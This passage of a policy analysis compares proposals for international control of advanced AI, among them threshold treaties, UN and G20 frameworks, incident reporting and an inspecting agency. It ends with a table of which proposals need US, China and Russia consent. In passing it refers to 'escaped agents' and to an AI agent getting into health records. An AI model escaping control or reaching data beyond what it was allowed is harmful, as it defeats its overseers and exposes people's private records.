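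Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, thinks this approach is too slow. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he says a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could enforce their existing laws on AI and computer crime today and threaten executives with prison. That is a good way to deal with careless companies but not with intelligence services, which foreign courts cannot easily punish. Governments could also start setting up an agency while enforcing those laws.

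#### Treaties triggered by a threshold

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would impose duties only on developers who use more than a set amount of computing power. These developers would need audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. Most companies would never reach the threshold, so the treaty would place little burden on them.

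A fixed computing threshold becomes less effective over time because the same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model of a given performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* therefore calls for the threshold to fall over time. But a falling threshold would eventually apply to universities and small firms, and inspectors would have far more organizations to monitor.

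A threshold based on what a model can do would stay useful for longer. For example, the duties might begin when a model can break into a well-defended practice network without human help. States would first need the shared testing standards, and developers would have to be honest about models they hadn't released. Either kind of threshold could slow the spread of hacking ability but would do little about weapon systems, because the software that guides a drone is often small, and ordinary commercial models can draft target lists.

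Amodei's suggestions to the Security Council were more cautious. He wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify commitments. Almost everyone could accept that ban because the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits the weapons themselves. The ban might still get rivals used to checking AI together. None of the briefers' main proposals, as Xinhua reports them, would limit how armies use AI in conventional weapons.

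At a conference in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a broader proposal, calling on states to develop within a year a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" with independent oversight (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He suggested beginning with common safety standards, a system for evaluating risks and minimum requirements for oversight, according to Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*. In the same speech, he separately called for action against autonomous weapons. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for either.

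### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants a political agreement instead of a treaty. It takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham hopes its leaders will adopt a "Manchester Compact" that November. Downing Street describes four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
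- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

In the meantime, AISI will publish its draft standards and offer its expertise to other countries. The G20 is attractive because its members include the United States, China, Russia, India and Türkiye. Its leaders can approve a political text in one weekend that diplomats would take years to turn into a treaty. But the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations aren't binding, so a later government could abandon them.

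The compact will probably leave out military use, either expressly or by saying nothing about it. Its main principle, that humans must always retain control over AI systems, would cover Maven and every autonomous drone if read literally, but nothing else in the announcement suggests that Britain intends this. The announcement never mentions armed forces, and its checks apply to developers, not to the governments that buy from them. The aim of keeping AI from "bad actors" implies that states are not among them. Britain was also reluctant to accept binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

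The G20 can address what governments do as well as what companies do. At the 2015 Antalya summit, its leaders affirmed that international law applies to states' conduct in cyberspace and that no country should hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. US officials later accused China of doing so anyway, so the promise had a limited effect at best. Burnham launched the idea of the compact while discussing the attack on the DWP, and a sentence on warning other countries about escaped agents, including military ones, would fit its aims. It would be much harder to get the United States or Russia to accept a sentence on targeting software.

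### Which proposals need the major powers

| Proposal | Test it would improve most | Consent of the US, China and Russia | Could others start without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol | Legal force | All three must at least not object | No |
| Treaty outside the CCW | Legal force | Not needed | Yes, but it would bind only its members |
| Ban on releasing autonomous cyber agents | Scope | Needed from all three to have much effect | A smaller group could make the promise first |
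| Dubber and Lazar's defensive measures | Effect | Not needed | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Scope | Needed mainly from the US and China, where most developers are | Partly |
| Testing standards | Checking | Needed for access to American and Chinese models before release | Partly |
| Warnings about broken encryption | Effect | Needed mainly from the US | Partly, using other countries' own researchers |
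| Inspecting agency | Checking | Needed from the US and China | States could found it, but it would have little to inspect |
| Threshold treaty | Legal force | Needed from the US and China | Not usefully |
| Guterres's framework | Membership | Not needed for a General Assembly vote | Yes, as a non-binding text |
| Manchester Compact | Membership | Needed from all three | Not as a G20 text |

Russia's consent matters a great deal for agreements on weapons but little for agreements on the most advanced models, because few of the leading developers are Russian. The consent of those developers' home governments matters more for models than for weapons. An agreement on testing or incidents could work without Russia if the United States and China joined, but the rest of the world can't make one work without the United States.

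Talks can begin over the objections of major powers. In late 2025, the General Assembly voted 167 to five to hold informal exchanges on military AI, with the United States and Russia against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. But informal exchanges are easy to start without the major powers because they require nothing of those states.

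Smaller countries have more influence over companies than over armies. The signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian appeal include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and the president of the European Commission. Together, these governments could make prompt incident reports a condition of selling AI in their markets, and the EU has already begun to do something similar through its code of practice. An American developer selling there would then have to tell Australia when an agent got into Australian health records, even if the US government preferred to wait. The US might respond with tariffs, so the countries would be wise to act together.
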